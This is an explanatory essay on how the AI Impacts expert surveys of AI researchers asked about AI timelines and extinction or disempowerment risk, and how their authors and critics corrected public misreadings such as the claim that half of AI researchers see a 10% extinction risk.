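# How the authors of AI researcher surveys have corrected public misreadings of their results

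## What the surveys ask, and how the first results were explained in 2017

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts, a small research organisation in Berkeley, California, asks people who publish AI research when machines will match human workers and how good or bad the consequences might be. Katja Grace has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People who are alarmed about AI and people who find the alarm silly both cite the results as evidence that experts agree with them, often inaccurately. Grace and her co-authors have replied with blog posts, interviews, corrected pages and eventually AI Impacts' long *FAQ* of 2025, in which Grace conceded that thin descriptions of the method may have caused some of the misreadings.

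### Who answers, and what they read

AI Impacts selects experts from the author lists of leading publication venues rather than by reputation, then looks for their email addresses and writes to them individually. The invitation describes the topic vaguely, as progress in the field, and does not mention risk. For the first round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, and 738 responded. In 2023 AI Impacts added four venues and received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of the people with a working address. The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents.

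Respondents read careful definitions that headlines rarely include. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also includes an instruction to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. A machine therefore counts once someone could build it, even if no employer adopts it.

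Other respondents get a question about jobs instead of the HLMI question. They estimate dates for the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated and estimate a date for that too. After that, they estimate a date for full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They are again told to think about feasibility.

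AI Impacts splits both groups once more. Half the respondents say how many years will pass before the event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half give the chance that it happens within 10, 20 or 50 years (the fixed-years framing). In every round the fixed-years framing has produced later dates, even though both framings ask for points on the same curve and should give the same results. A change in answers caused by a change in wording that should not matter is called a framing effect, and the ESPAI has many of them.

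The numbers about catastrophe come from two further questions. In the extremely bad outcome question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their answers are therefore conditional on HLMI arriving, and the "e.g." lets them count catastrophes other than extinction in the last category.

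In 2022, AI Impacts added a question about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has three variants.

| Variant | Cause that respondents judge | Time limit | In use since |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | none | 2022 |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 2022 |
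| 100-year | "future AI advances" | next 100 years | 2023 |

The survey software randomly assigns each respondent one variant, partly to save time and partly to test whether wording changes the answers. Far fewer people therefore answer any one variant than take the survey. The control variant was answered by 661 people in 2023 and only 162 in 2022. Because the assignment is random, each small group is still a fair sample of all respondents, though a noisier one.

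In both years, the median probability was 10% for the control variant and 5% for the general variant. These answers are inconsistent. An AI catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of AI catastrophe, so the control variant should never get the higher probability.

### Ten invented answers

Suppose ten people answer the general variant, and their answers, in order, are 0%, 0%, 1%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 25% and 60%.

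The median is the middle answer. With ten people there are two middle answers, both 5% here, so the median is a 5% chance. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by ten, which is 12%. Four of the ten people, or 40%, gave a chance of at least 10%. All three numbers correctly describe the same ten people, so a writer can choose whichever one best alarms or reassures readers.

The mean, the median and the share answering at least 10% also respond differently to changes in the answers. If the person at 60% changes her answer to 100%, the mean rises to 16% while the median and the share stay the same. If the two people at 10% had answered 9%, the share would fall by half and the median would not change. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and "at least 10%" can include many more people than "more than 10%" (here four against two). A median of 10% supports the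 statement "half of the respondents gave a 10% chance or higher", but it doesn't show how much higher their answers were.

Dates need an extra step. Each respondent supplies three points, and the authors fit a smooth curve to them (a gamma cumulative distribution function, by least squares) to estimate that person's probability for every future year. They then average the curves. If F<sub>i</sub>(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the event happening within t years, the aggregate forecast is

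F(t) = (1/N) × Σ F<sub>i</sub>(t)

and the published date is the t at which F(t) reaches 50%. So the headline year is the middle of an averaged curve. Nobody in the sample need have named it, and it usually differs from the plain median of the years people wrote down. A full distribution, meaning a display of every respondent's answer, avoids the choice among summaries altogether, at the price of being harder to quote.

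### Five misreadings

The same mistakes turn up again and again in public use of these surveys.

- Writers take the respondents for all AI researchers. In 2016 nearly four authors stayed silent for each one who answered. Survey researchers call this unit non-response, and it does harm if the silent people think differently. "Half of those who answered" is the safe wording.
- Writers take a 5% probability for 5% of people. In the invented example nobody's view is "5% of us expect extinction": six of the ten give a chance of 5% or more, and one thinks catastrophe more likely than not.
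- Writers cut "extinction or disempowerment" down to "extinction". AI Impacts concedes that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that some written comments suggest the portion is low.
- Critics take a small question count for a sign that respondents skipped the question. Skipping does happen, and its name is item non-response, but random assignment accounts for nearly all of the shortfall.
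- Writers take one framing's date for the forecast, when another wording of nearly the same question gives a date decades away.

These errors mislead readers in different ways. Leaving out "disempowerment" makes the result sound more lethal. Reporting a probability as the number of researchers who hold a view makes the result sound like a fringe opinion, and the mistake about question counts makes the whole survey look worthless.

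Authors can respond to misreadings in three ways, each of which concedes something different. They can correct other people's claims, which places the error outside their own work. They can correct their own report. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) does this in a footnote, which moves the HLMI date from the 2022 survey from 2059 to 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. Or they can make a report harder to misuse in advance, for instance by printing rival framings side by side. The third response is the hardest to assess, because nobody can count the misquotations it prevented. The 2016 survey drew all three responses within about a year of publication.

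### The press in 2017

Respondents filled in the first survey in May and June 2016, and the paper went online as a preprint about a year later. Grace apologised for the delay and explained that the team had been trying to keep the results newsworthy for academic publishers. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *How well can we actually predict the future?*, said that Altmetric, which tracks online attention to research, ranked it the 16th most discussed paper of 2017.

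AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists 23 pieces of coverage, in outlets ranging from the BBC and Newsweek to a Finnish technology magazine and a website for translators, with a line or two on what each emphasised. Most only summarised the findings. The coverage often mentioned the gap between the forecasts of researchers who had studied in Asia (30 years to HLMI) and those who had studied in North America (74 years), the economic effects of automation, and the median 5% chance given to an extremely bad outcome.

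According to AI Impacts, journalists usually described that 5% as low. The Daily Mail and the Finnish magazine *Tekniikan Maailma* treated it as relatively good news, and New Scientist found it less alarming than the prospect of social upheaval. Axios emphasized the risks. These are not strictly misreadings, because whether a 5% chance of something like human extinction counts as low is a matter of judgement, and Grace and her co-authors had themselves put the finding under a heading that called good outcomes likely and catastrophic ones possible. Grace's own judgement was different. In *Some survey results!*, her first post on the results, Grace (2017) wrote that such a guess by scientists about their own project was "worthy of special note", but added in the same sentence that it might turn out to be a misuse of small probabilities. Later corrections seldom include this much doubt about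 the headline number.

The list contains one direct rebuttal. MIT Technology Review had suggested that readers should be suspicious of "40 years", because forecasters will retire in roughly that time and never have to face the result. AI Impacts replied in a parenthesis, without giving reasons, that it found no evidence for this theory. The paper does contain a relevant test. If researchers were naming their own retirement dates, senior researchers should give shorter forecasts than junior ones. Grace and colleagues regressed the HLMI forecasts on seniority and found no clear relationship. The coefficient was 0.10, with a standard error of 0.13, and its sign was the opposite of what the theory implies. This does not rule out a looser version of the theory, in which people say "40 years" to mean "a long time from now". The median answer in the fixed-probabilities framing was exactly 40, which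 is consistent with that version.

### The gap between tasks and jobs

The most serious problem of interpretation was in the paper's own results, in which respondents gave two very different dates for what looks like one event.

| 2016 answers | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of years to a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Median chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
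| Median chance within the longest span offered | 30% (40 years) | 3% (50 years) |
| Aggregate forecast, years to a 50% chance | 45 | 122 |

(The spans in the third row differ because of a typing error. On its results page, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the organisation admits that the HLMI group saw 40 years where it should have seen 50.)

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI. The forecasts put it 77 years later. Grace and colleagues mention this gap only briefly in the main text, where they call the jobs question "logically similar" and note that the answers were much later. They discuss framing effects in the supplement, but only the effect of asking about fixed years or fixed probabilities.

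The abstract arguably made things worse. It gives even odds that machines will beat people at every task within 45 years, and the same odds of AI "automating all human jobs" within 120. Respondents had been told to ignore adoption, so the two forecasts conflict, but a quick reader could explain the 75-year gap as the time employers would need to bring the machines in. According to AI Impacts' list, TechRepublic reported the two figures as separate lessons, with machines exceeding human capability "at all jobs" within 45 years and all jobs being automated within 122. Other writers kept just one. A Spanish legal-services site that linked to AI Impacts ran a headline, credited to El País, saying that machines will not pension us off until 2140, a date that fits only the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL). Another Spanish headline used a figure of 40 years for the future of AI.

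Grace's post of 8 June 2017 was much blunter than the paper. She wrote that asking about specific jobs "massively changes HLMI forecasts". At the 20-year mark, the two medians differed by a factor of a thousand. Under the heading "Some notes on interpreting the paper", she stated the logical problem outright and called it a large framing effect. She also gave the plain medians for every combination of framings, and apologised that the table was not simple.

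The term "framing effect" works well as a warning against quoting either date alone, but it is less secure as an explanation. In the report of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues later wrote that they did not know what caused the gap, which had reappeared in every round, and they listed possible causes. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL group alone considers particular occupations first, which may make the difficulties more vivid. Some people may also have been thinking about adoption despite the instruction. If any of these is the cause, the two groups were partly answering different questions. The groups were also made up of different people, so the gap could arise without anyone contradicting themselves.

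There is also a sign of confusion within the jobs group. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that an occupation "among the final ones" would be automated within 100 years, but gave the same chance for all occupations within 90 years. If the same people had answered both parts consistently, the second figure could not be smaller than the first.

Grace's notes also explained how the paper's timeline figure could mislead. The figure mixes milestones from three sets of questions, and people give earlier dates for narrow tasks, such as "math research", than for occupations, such as "AI researcher". A reader who saw "math research" much earlier on the timeline could wrongly conclude that the respondents think their own work is harder to automate than mathematics. As Grace put it, "the '-er' is all-important". She posted a new version of the figure with each set of questions in its own colour.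 Grace, the paper's lead author, made these corrections within weeks of publication, but she made them on a blog, while the press had the original figure and abstract.

In August 2018, Grace told Wiblin and Harris that the team had expected its two definitions to produce similar answers but had got very different ones. She said that asking machine-learning researchers directly for a date was "probably pretty uninformative", and that she would count their dates as a small amount of evidence and combine them with other methods. This went beyond correcting misquotations, because she thought even an accurately quoted date deserved little weight.

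### Every answer in a column

The paper reported the extremely bad outcome question as a single row of medians: 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to 80%, but each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%, so the row can't match any one person's answers. It also doesn't show how many people thought an extremely bad outcome was likely or how many gave it no chance.

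On 28 June 2017, Grace (2017) published the individual answers in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*. Her chart has one column for each of 355 people, arranged roughly from most to least optimistic. Each column is divided into five coloured parts that show how that person split the 100% between outcomes. The chart makes clear that each probability is one person's estimate, so it is hard to misread 5% as a share of the respondents. It also shows how widely the answers varied, from people who expected almost only good outcomes to people who gave the worst one a high probability. The paper had similarly plotted a sample of individual date forecasts in grey behind the averaged curve.

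The short text under the chart addresses several misunderstandings that later became common. Grace answered the question of how many researchers had not responded, and what they thought, with "nearly four times as many, and we don't know." She explained that the invitation was deliberately uninformative, so that people could not decide whether to take part based on their views about AI risk. She also warned that people who think disaster is likely may not support safety research, since they might consider the situation hopeless. She concluded that the data represented "a reasonable slice" of researchers publishing in good venues.

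That seems about right, with two reservations. A quarter of those who agreed to take the survey dropped out before this question, so the chart omits their views. Those who answered also differed from those who did not. Grace and her co-authors compared respondents with a random sample of authors who had not responded and called the differences small, but some were not trivial: respondents had spent 8.6 years in the field on average, against 11.1 for nonrespondents, and had about 2,700 citations against 4,500. Neither seniority nor citations predicted when respondents expected HLMI, which is reassuring about those dates, but the paper has no equivalent check for the answers about catastrophe. At the time, the blog Slate Star Codex judged the sample "a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion in the field".

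The full distribution of answers about catastrophe was therefore public by mid-2017, at least five years before the best-known misquotations. Those came in 2022 and 2023 and drew on the question about extinction or disempowerment, which did not exist when Grace made her chart.

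## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% extinction risk, 2022-2023

AI Impacts closed its second survey on 3 August 2022, and Grace posted the first results on its blog the next day. By the following spring, speakers and columnists were telling large audiences that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. This claim was close to one of the survey's results, but its wording differed in several places. The best-known rebuttal used a calculation that was less accurate than the claim.

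### The blog post and the wiki page

Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, briefly summarized the findings and linked to a longer page, which she called preliminary. She labelled one paragraph "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%" ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe). She had added two questions that asked about "human extinction explicitly" because the old question about extremely bad outcomes had come to seem ambiguous to her.

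Both survey questions ask about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace, who ran the survey, put those words in footnotes to the post she published the day the results came out. In the body of the post she wrote of "human extinction from AI in general", which made her the first person to publicly describe the question as being about extinction alone.

The post also omits how many people AI Impacts invited and how many answered. AI Impacts called the post "terse" in its later FAQ. The longer page became a wiki page, which AI Impacts last updated on 26 May 2023, and it includes some of the missing information.

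| | Blog post, August 2022 | Wiki page, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited and responding | not given | about 4,271 and 738 (17%) |
| Full wording of the extinction or disempowerment questions | in footnotes | in the main text |
| Answers on extremely bad outcomes | median, share at 10% or more, share at 0% | the same, plus means and a chart of every answer |
| Why the narrower question got the higher median | different people answered, near a dividing line | noise, or a known bias in judging probabilities |
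| Number who answered each extinction or disempowerment question | not given | not given |
| Share giving 10% or more on those questions | not given | not given |

On the wiki page, AI Impacts also described how it found email addresses and which answers it threw out, such as probabilities that fell as the number of years rose. It explained that a median of 5% means at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more. It also explained that each participant received a random subset of the questions, and that only some of them got a question about extinction or disempowerment. But the only count on the page is 738 responses, "some partial", and the page does not give the number of people whose answers produced the 10% median.

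Grace and colleagues published the number of answers to each question in January 2024, in their report on the next survey. In 2022, 149 people had answered the general variant of the extinction question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%. Another 162 had answered the variant about human inability to control AI, with a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5%. The question about extremely bad outcomes had 559 answers. Before the 2024 report, critics had to count the answers themselves from the raw data AI Impacts had released, as they did in 2023.

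### How the claim was worded

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made the claim famous in a talk on 9 March 2023, a date given in the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*. They co-founded the Center, which campaigns about the harms of social media and AI. Harris told the audience that 50% of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". BroBible, an entertainment site, reported those words but left the probability out of its headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*. Harris was probably not the first to make the claim, since one of its critics traces it to the end of 2022.

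The physicist Max Tegmark repeated the claim in Time magazine on 25 April, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). He asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an incoming asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, then wrote that a recent survey had found the same about AI researchers and AI. He made the claim twice, linking to AI Impacts both times, and changed "half of AI researchers" to "half of all AI researchers" the second time.

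The wording of the claim also changed in two other accounts. According to a summary of a television interview posted as *Video Link*, Raskin pointed to a survey in which nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023), a column about the talk, described the researchers as people Harris and Raskin had personally spoken to.

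| Version | Who holds the view | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control variant, as asked | half of 162 respondents | extinction or similar disempowerment | human inability to control AI |
| Harris, in the talk | half of AI researchers | extinction | human inability to control AI |
| Tegmark | half of (all) AI researchers | extinction | AI |
| Raskin, on television | nearly half of those surveyed | extremely bad, like extinction | AI |
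| Manila Bulletin | half of the researchers "they spoke to" | extinction | human inability to control AI |

Harris kept the cause and the threshold right. He left out disempowerment, and he turned respondents into researchers at large.

Tegmark made both of those changes and a third, less obvious one. By removing the words about control, he attached the narrower question's result to the general variant, which had a median of 5%. With 149 answers to that variant, at least 75 people must have answered 5% or less, so at most 74 can have answered 10% or more. That is just under half, and the actual share may be lower.

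Raskin's television version is the best of them. It matches the question about an extremely bad outcome, to which 48% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and keeps that question's vaguer wording. It omits only the condition that HLMI exists at some point. The line is short and defensible, and the question it reflects received more than three times as many answers as the one behind the line Harris used on stage.

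None of the five versions mentions that a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, which Grace had reported in the same paragraph as the 48%. A listener who hears only about the worried half will probably assume the other half gave answers around 5%.

Harris and Raskin also illustrated the number with an airplane. Suppose, Raskin said in the interview, that half of the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. The comparison correctly conveys that a 10% chance of disaster is large, but it suggests a finished machine that its builders have inspected and that is about to take off. The control variant is about "future advanced AI systems" and sets no time limit, so most of the respondents were guessing about technology that no one had designed.

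### The 4% response rate

On 9 May 2023 the Swedish writer Mathias Sundin published a rebuttal, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, on the site Warp News. He had obtained the number of responses to each question. He divided the 162 people who answered the control variant by the 4,271 people invited and called the result, 4%, the question's response rate. He also divided 162 by the 738 people who took the survey and wrote that the result, 22%, was still low.

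Both divisions are wrong for the same reason. A response rate is the share of people asked a question who answer it, and AI Impacts asked this question of only a random subset of those who took the survey. Suppose all 4,271 invited researchers had completed the survey and answered every question they saw. If the software had shown the control variant to 22% of them, about 940 people would have answered it. Sundin's method would then give a response rate of 22%, even though everyone who was asked the question had answered it.

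The same numbers give a better estimate of the question's response rate. If 162 of the 738 participants received the control variant, about 938 of the people invited would have received it had everyone taken part, and 162 out of 938 is 17%. This must equal the response rate of the whole survey, because random assignment reduces the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

That calculation assumes that nobody skipped the question or left before reaching it, which is too generous for 2022 because some of the 738 responses were partial. AI Impacts has not published how many people saw each question that year, but the extremely bad outcome question allows a rough check. If the software showed it to everybody, 179 participants skipped it or left early, and the 559 who answered are 13% of those invited. The true rate is probably between 13% and 17%. The 4% figure is wrong, but a rate in that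 range, though ordinary for a survey of busy specialists, still leaves plenty of room for bias.

The small count does have a real cost, which is noise. If the true share of people at 10% or more is one half, the usual 95% margin for a random sample of 162 is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 0.077

or about 8 percentage points either way. The finding is then "somewhere between 42% and 58%, among the sort of people who answer". Had all 738 participants received the control variant, the margin would have been under 4 points, so AI Impacts paid for its comparison of wordings by roughly doubling the uncertainty on each one. For the 48% on extremely bad outcomes the margin is about 4 points. "Half" was never more precise than that, though nothing in these margins makes it unreasonable.

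Sundin reports that exactly 81 of the 162 gave a risk of 10% or higher, which doesn't quite fit the published median of 10%. With 162 answers, the median is the average of the 81st and 82nd, counting up from the lowest. For the median to be 10%, both of those answers must be 10%, unless nobody answered exactly 10%, which is hard to believe of such a round number. At least 82 people must then have given 10% or more. The difference of one person hardly matters, but it favors Harris, because it means slightly more than half of those who answered that question gave 10% or more.

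Some of Sundin's other objections are better. The respondents were authors at two machine-learning conferences, not a sample of all AI researchers. The survey had two questions about extinction or disempowerment, and people making the claim cited the one with the higher answer. They also ignored that 110 respondents (20%) gave at least even odds to an extremely good outcome, compared with 50 (9%) for an extremely bad one. Sundin also objected to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote in the New York Times of "over 700 top academics". That many people took the survey, but only 162 answered this question.

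But Sundin made errors of his own. He headed one passage "The claim: Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us", which nobody had claimed. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance thinks survival is nine times as likely. His title also overstates his case. Even if the response rate had been 4%, that would have left the claim unproven without showing that fewer than half of AI researchers see a 10% risk.

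### Why a narrower question should not get a higher answer

The objection about picking the higher of two answers deserves more attention than the 4% did, because it concerns the inconsistency between the two variants. If the same people had answered both consistently, nobody would have given a higher answer to the control variant than to the general one, so the medians could not have been 10% for the control variant and 5% for the general one.

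Nobody answered both questions, though, so the difference doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. In her first post, Grace called the result weird and suggested a mundane explanation: the questions went to different people, and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Because so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and few fall in between, a small number of people can move the median from one to the other.

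The counts show how few it could have been. At most 74 of the 149 people on the general variant gave 10% or more, which is 49.7%. At least 82 of the 162 on the control variant did, which is 50.6%. The medians differ by a factor of two, yet they are compatible with a difference of one percentage point in the share of people at 10% or above. (The real difference may be larger. The medians set only this minimum.)

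On the wiki page, AI Impacts kept noise as one explanation and added the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it matches a familiar picture. Because of this tendency, an outcome can seem more probable when a cause is given. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" brings a particular story to mind, whereas respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to think of their own, and some may not.

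The means are less sensitive than the medians to the gap between 5% and 10%, so they offer a rough test of whether chance explains the difference between the two questions. In 2022 the means differed by 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, which could plausibly be chance. A year later the same two questions went to far more people. The medians were again 5% and 10%, but the means differed by 3.2 points with a standard error of about 1.2, which is unlikely to be chance. Grace's first guess was reasonable given the data she had in August 2022, but it now looks more likely that the wording raises the answers.

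The claim that "half of them say 10%" therefore depends partly on a phrase that logically should have lowered the number. The respondents' median estimate for AI catastrophe in general was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, so Grace's informal "5-10%" was a fairer summary than the claim that spread. Still, "about half at 10% or more" does not rest on the control variant alone, since 48% of a larger group gave at least 10% on the question about extremely bad outcomes.

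### Grace's responses in March and April 2023

Grace published her main clarification, AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, on 8 March 2023. The Center for Humane Technology dates its talk to the following day, so she cannot have been answering it. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* includes a chart with one column for each respondent, like the one Grace had made in 2017 from the answers to the 2016 survey. This time she sorted the columns by the probability each person gave to the worst outcome. Readers can therefore pick any threshold and see roughly what share of respondents gave a higher probability, which a single average cannot show. A second chart sorted the same answers from optimists to pessimists.

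She drew attention to what she called the "new big black bar of doom" at one end of the chart, which showed the respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance. Their share had risen from 3% to 9% since 2016. She also added the averages for the two bad outcomes and pointed out that, on average, respondents gave a 31% chance to AI making the world markedly worse.

Below the charts she addressed three possible misunderstandings. She explained that a median of 5% means the middle respondent gave a 5% chance, not that 5% of people expect disaster, which she said "would be much less alarming". She then considered whether "extremely bad" might cover many outcomes milder than extinction. Because the questions about extinction or disempowerment had produced similar medians, she guessed that much of the probability was for "human extinction levels of disaster". Finally, she considered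 whether worried people had been more likely to respond. AI Impacts had tried to limit this by usually paying for a completed survey ($50 in the final round) and by keeping the invitation vague.

The first of these is clearly right. The second, which Grace marked as a guess, is a fair inference about severity, but it can't distinguish extinction from disempowerment because the questions she relied on combine the two. Similar medians from different random groups are also weaker evidence than they seem, because so many answers are 5% or 10%.

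The third is the weakest, and Grace soon gave up part of it. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* asked what to make of the 17% response rate, and whether researchers who worry about AI might be more likely to finish the survey. Grace replied in April 2023 that this was possible, but that the effect was probably smaller than the reader might think. She again cited the vague invitation, along with her team's comparison of respondents and non-respondents after the 2016 survey. She added that payment had probably made little difference to the response rate, so it had "probably failed" to reduce bias as she had wanted.

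After that candid admission, the case rested on the wording of an email and a demographic check of different people six years earlier. In the same thread, someone answered the question with "very slightly, yes" and said they knew of no easy way to get much evidence. The thread also included a wish that a big conference would put a couple of the questions on its registration form, which would almost entirely avoid the problem.

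Grace also had evidence from 2022 that AI Impacts described only later. She had sent the invitations under various combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its alarm about AI. The versions with different logos got similar response rates, 8% to 9% before reminders. If worried researchers had been responding more to familiar names, the rates should have differed somewhat. She cautioned that this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

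Response bias could make the claim about "half of AI researchers" false. Suppose half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If such researchers were twice as likely as everyone else to take the survey, they would make up only a third of those invited. If they were one and a half times as likely, they would make up 40%. In either case, a very large minority of the field would still put the risk at 10% or more, which was what alarmed Tegmark.

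In March and April, Grace addressed response bias and the confusion between a probability and a share of people. She did not correct most of Harris and Tegmark's wording. She did not ask people to write "respondents" instead of "researchers", and she made the same mistake herself when she described the most worried group as having grown from "3% of the population". She quoted the phrase about disempowerment in full but did not warn readers against dropping it. She also did not say that the 10% median applied only to the control variant, and her charts could not show this because they covered the extremely bad outcome question and neither of the two questions behind the claim.

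She corrected a misreading of "5%" that makes the survey sound less worrying than it was, but passed over others that make it sound more worrying. I don't think one needs to suspect a motive, because in early March the famous version of the claim had barely begun to circulate. That excuse no longer applied when AI Impacts last updated its wiki page in late May, a month after Tegmark's article came out and more than two weeks after Sundin's. By then the page included a list of "notable citations" in the press, among them the New York Times essay to which Sundin objected, with no comment on their accuracy. It still didn't say how many people had answered each question, which would have been enough to answer the 4% argument.

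People who saw the charts still disagreed about what they showed. One commenter on the forum wrote that "almost all" machine-learning researchers seemed to understand that they might be "the baddies", and read the data as a consensus that their work was fairly likely to end in catastrophe. Another replied that the graphs directly above showed no such consensus, and that the median researcher still considered the field a net positive.

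## How the report of the 2023 survey presented its results

Much of the 2023 dispute over "half of AI researchers" concerned numbers that AI Impacts had collected but not reported. The team ran its third survey that October, posted a report as a preprint in January 2024 and revised it in April. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version in October 2025. The report includes most of what the 2022 pages lacked. But even in the journal version, the authors do not discuss what Harris, Tegmark or Sundin had said about the earlier results, or mention that anyone had misquoted those results. It is therefore only an inference that the authors had the misquotations in mind when they added several of the new features.

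| Feature | 2022 pages | 2023 report | Misreading it guards against | Did the authors give this reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers to each question | only the total, 738 | beside nearly every result | a small count means people skipped the question | no |
| Variants of the extinction or disempowerment question | two wordings, with medians | three wordings in one table, with counts, means and medians | one variant's result stands for all of them | partly: they put the differing words in bold to emphasise them |
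| Share giving at least 10% | extremely bad outcome question only | a range across four questions, 38% to 51% | "half" holds however one asks | no, though they tie the range to the wording |
| Individual answers | a chart of views on outcomes | the same kind of chart, plus individual date forecasts behind the average | the average is a consensus | yes |
| Map of who received which question | an explanation in words | a diagram with percentages | a small count means people skipped the question | no |
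| Respondents compared with non-respondents | no new comparison | an appendix | respondents stand for all researchers | yes |

### Counts and routes

The survey software gave about half of the 2023 respondents the general variant of the extinction or disempowerment question, which received 1,321 answers. About a quarter each got the control and 100-year variants, which received 661 and 655. Sundin's method from the year before, dividing one variant's answers by everyone invited, would give the control variant a "response rate" of 3.6% (661 of the 18,459 people with working addresses). Adding the three groups together gives 2,637 people, or 14.3%, which is close to the 15% who took the survey at all. The preprint includes the numbers needed for this calculation, whereas in 2022 readers had to download the raw data to find even the figure of 162.

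The authors also report how often people skipped questions. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic, free-response and conditional questions. The lowest figure was 90.3%, for a question about when machines could fully automate the job of AI researcher. These figures are a good reply to Sundin, but the authors present them as evidence that skipping could not have biased the results much.

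In the journal version, Grace and colleagues replaced the diagram with flow charts showing the number of answers they analysed, including one for 2022. They also reported that only 536 of the 738 people in the 2022 survey (73%) finished it, against 95% in 2023. Some questions therefore had few answers in 2022 both because they were randomly assigned and because people left the survey early. The question about extremely bad outcomes went to all participants, and 559 of 738 answered it in 2022, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. Sundin's 4% was still wrong, but he had some reason to suspect that answers were missing, and the 2022 completion rate was not published until more than two years after his article.

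### Four questions and four shares

Here are the 2023 results for everything the survey asked about catastrophe on this scale.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general variant | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, control variant | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
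| Extinction or disempowerment, 100-year variant | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The control variant's median is twice the general variant's, but the shares of answers at 10% or more are only about four percentage points apart. The 2022 counts suggested this pattern, and the last column is stronger evidence for it.

The same column shows how much Tegmark's version of the claim depended on the choice of question. With the 2023 data, "half give at least a 10% chance" is right for the control variant, slightly high for the general variant, and clearly too high for the other two questions. The abstract's range of 38% to 51% covers all four questions and shows how far the answer moves when the question changes. It can be mistaken for a margin of error, but the usual 95% margin on the control variant alone is about 4 points either way.

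The sentence introducing the three extinction or disempowerment results contains a mistake that remains in the journal version. Both versions say that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, while the accompanying chart counts people who gave "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because the median on the control variant was 10%, which means that at most half of those respondents, not 51%, can have answered above 10%. Many people answered exactly 10%, so a writer who copies the sentence instead of the chart could greatly overstate the share who answered above 10%.

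A less visible problem is that the means are inconsistent. The mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome is 9%, while the mean for the general variant of the extinction question is 16.2%. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because extinction and permanent disempowerment are presumably extremely bad outcomes, and respondents to the outcome question were also told to assume that HLMI arrives. The difference can't come from asking different people, since everyone who answered one of the three variants had also been given the outcome question. The report nevertheless calls the answers "mostly consistent", citing medians of 5% or 10%, and suggests that most of the probability people put on extremely bad outcomes was for extinction or similar disempowerment.

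The difference may be partly due to format, since respondents dividing 100% among five outcomes have four other boxes to fill, unlike those asked for a single probability. The paper does not discuss this, and format can't fully explain the difference, because the two means were much closer in 2022, at 14% and 15.7%. The low end of the 38% to 51% range still comes from a question with a different format from the other three.

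The report does less to stop people from shortening "extinction or disempowerment" to "extinction", and journalists who do so are following its own labels. The preprint prints each question in full, but the table's caption describes the results as the probability that AI causes human extinction. The section heading in both the preprint and the journal version is "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?"

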